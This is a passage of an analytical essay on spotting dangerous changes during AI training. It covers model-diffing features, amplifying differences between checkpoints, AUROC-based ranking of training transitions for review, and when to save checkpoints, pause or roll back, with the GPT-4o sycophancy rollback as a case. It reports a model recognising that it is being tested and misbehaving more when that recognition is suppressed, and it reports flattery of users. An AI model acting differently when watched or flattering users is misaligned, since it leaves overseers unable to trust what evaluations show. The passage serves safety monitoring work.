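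The comparison revealed something that a misbehaviour score could not, because the score was already perfect. The finding was not a complete surprise, since the researchers had already seen the model say that it was being tested. The choice of prompts also steered the search towards danger. On random chat questions, the features that rose most mainly represented conversation formatting. Even on the tempting scenarios, the top ten included features for word fragments and JavaScript code, and people picked out the ones that mattered.

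A second method turned up something less expected. It exaggerates the difference between two models by changing the score of every possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

With α = 1, a token whose score rose from 2 to 3 gets a score of 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and was noticeably blunt, sometimes offering a mistaken user "a reality check" at the start of its reply. Anthropic takes this as a sign that too much training against flattery might make a model rude. The researchers had not described rudeness beforehand, and whether it's a fault depends on how much bluntness users want.

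### How many reviews a ranking saves

The value of a ranking can be worked out from its AUROC. Suppose a training run contains 200 transitions, one of them dangerous, and a developer examines them in order of some signal. Each of the 199 safe transitions comes before the dangerous one with probability 1 − AUROC, ignoring ties. The expected position of the dangerous one is therefore

1 + (1 − AUROC) × 199.

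The table uses AUROCs from the fine-tuning experiments of Nghiem and colleagues.

| Order of review | AUROC | Expected reviews to reach the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | About 100 |
| Training loss | 0.763 | 48 |
| Size of drift | 0.959 | 9 |
| Drift along seven named traits | 0.989 | 3 |

Ranking by the size of drift alone, without naming any trait, reduces the expected number of reviews from about 100 to 9. Naming the traits removes only another six. Those six reviews hardly matter if each takes a minute, as with Hodoscope's actions, but they matter a good deal if each takes a specialist a week. The expected number of reviews also grows with the length of the list. If one of 20,000 transitions is dangerous, an AUROC of 0.959 puts it at position 821 on average.

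These figures assume that the AUROC measured on short fine-tuning runs also holds for the transitions of a real training run. It may well be lower there, because more than half of the safe checkpoints in the experiments came from runs that barely changed the model, whereas a real run contains many large and useful changes. If the AUROC were 0.7, the expected number of reviews would rise from 9 to 61.

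The other assumption is that the reviewer recognises the danger on sight. If she recognises it half the time, even a perfect ranking leads to its discovery only half the time. That rate is realistic for some reviewers. The auditing agent of Minder and colleagues did no better than that on models with emergent misalignment when it could not send them prompts.

Even if the dangerous transition is ninth on average, reviewing nine transitions may not be enough. One signal might rank the dangerous transition first 92% of the time and at a random position otherwise. Another might always rank it somewhere in the first 17. Both have an AUROC of about 0.96 and an expected position of about 9. A developer who always stops after 20 reviews would miss about 7% of the dangers with the first signal and none with the second. She also doesn't know whether her run contains a danger at all, because the signal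 ranks some transition first either way.

### Acting before a verdict

A developer can sometimes act on a ranking before anyone has explained the change. Let p be the probability that the change is dangerous, L the loss that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting. Acting now makes sense if

p × L > C.

Saving an extra checkpoint takes few resources. Suppose it takes 1 unit and would save 1,000 units of retraining if the change proved dangerous. Saving is then worthwhile whenever p, the probability that a transition is dangerous, exceeds 0.1%. With one dangerous transition in 200, the average p is 0.5%, so a developer with no ranking should save a checkpoint at every transition. Either of the two signals above would let her skip most of them. With the first, p is about 0.04% for each transition below the top of the list, and with the second, it is zero after the 17th.

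Pausing requires a higher p than saving an extra checkpoint. If a pause loses 100 units and would prevent a loss of 5,000, p has to exceed 2%. An average transition falls short of that, but the top of the list exceeds it, with p at 92% for the first signal and 6% for the second. These figures assume that every run contains a danger. If only one run in 100 does, they fall to 0.9% and 0.06%. Both are then too low to justify a pause, and only the first is high enough to justify saving an extra checkpoint.

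Two signals with nearly the same AUROC can warrant different actions, so a developer needs to know p to choose an action. Estimating p requires labelled cases from similar runs, or at least a defensible guess. L depends on what people want to avoid, so a change that might lead to sabotage should get a higher value than one that might lead to more goblins. A developer can estimate both p and L without knowing what this particular change does, so it can be reasonable to act before finding out.

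The GPT-4o update was a fairly easy case, at least in hindsight. Withholding it would have somewhat delayed an improvement that users seemed to like, and OpenAI could have used the time to find out what was bothering the testers. The company now calls the launch "the wrong call" and has committed to blocking releases on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. But the testers were experienced and knew the Model Spec, so their unease was already a judgement, however vague, and the case is weaker support for acting on a statistic that nobody has interpreted.

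OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, watched early use for two days, and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a hasty switch could have caused new problems. The rollback came after OpenAI had judged the model's behaviour, and it was possible only because the company still had an earlier version that it considered acceptable.

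Rolling back on a signal alone is riskier, because it discards the good changes along with the bad. If Anthropic had returned to the early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as soon as the features for fake content rose, it would have had a model that talked less about being tested but misbehaved slightly more often than the final model. When researchers suppressed recognition of tests in both models, misbehaviour also increased more in the early checkpoint, in some cases exceeding Claude Sonnet 4's rate.
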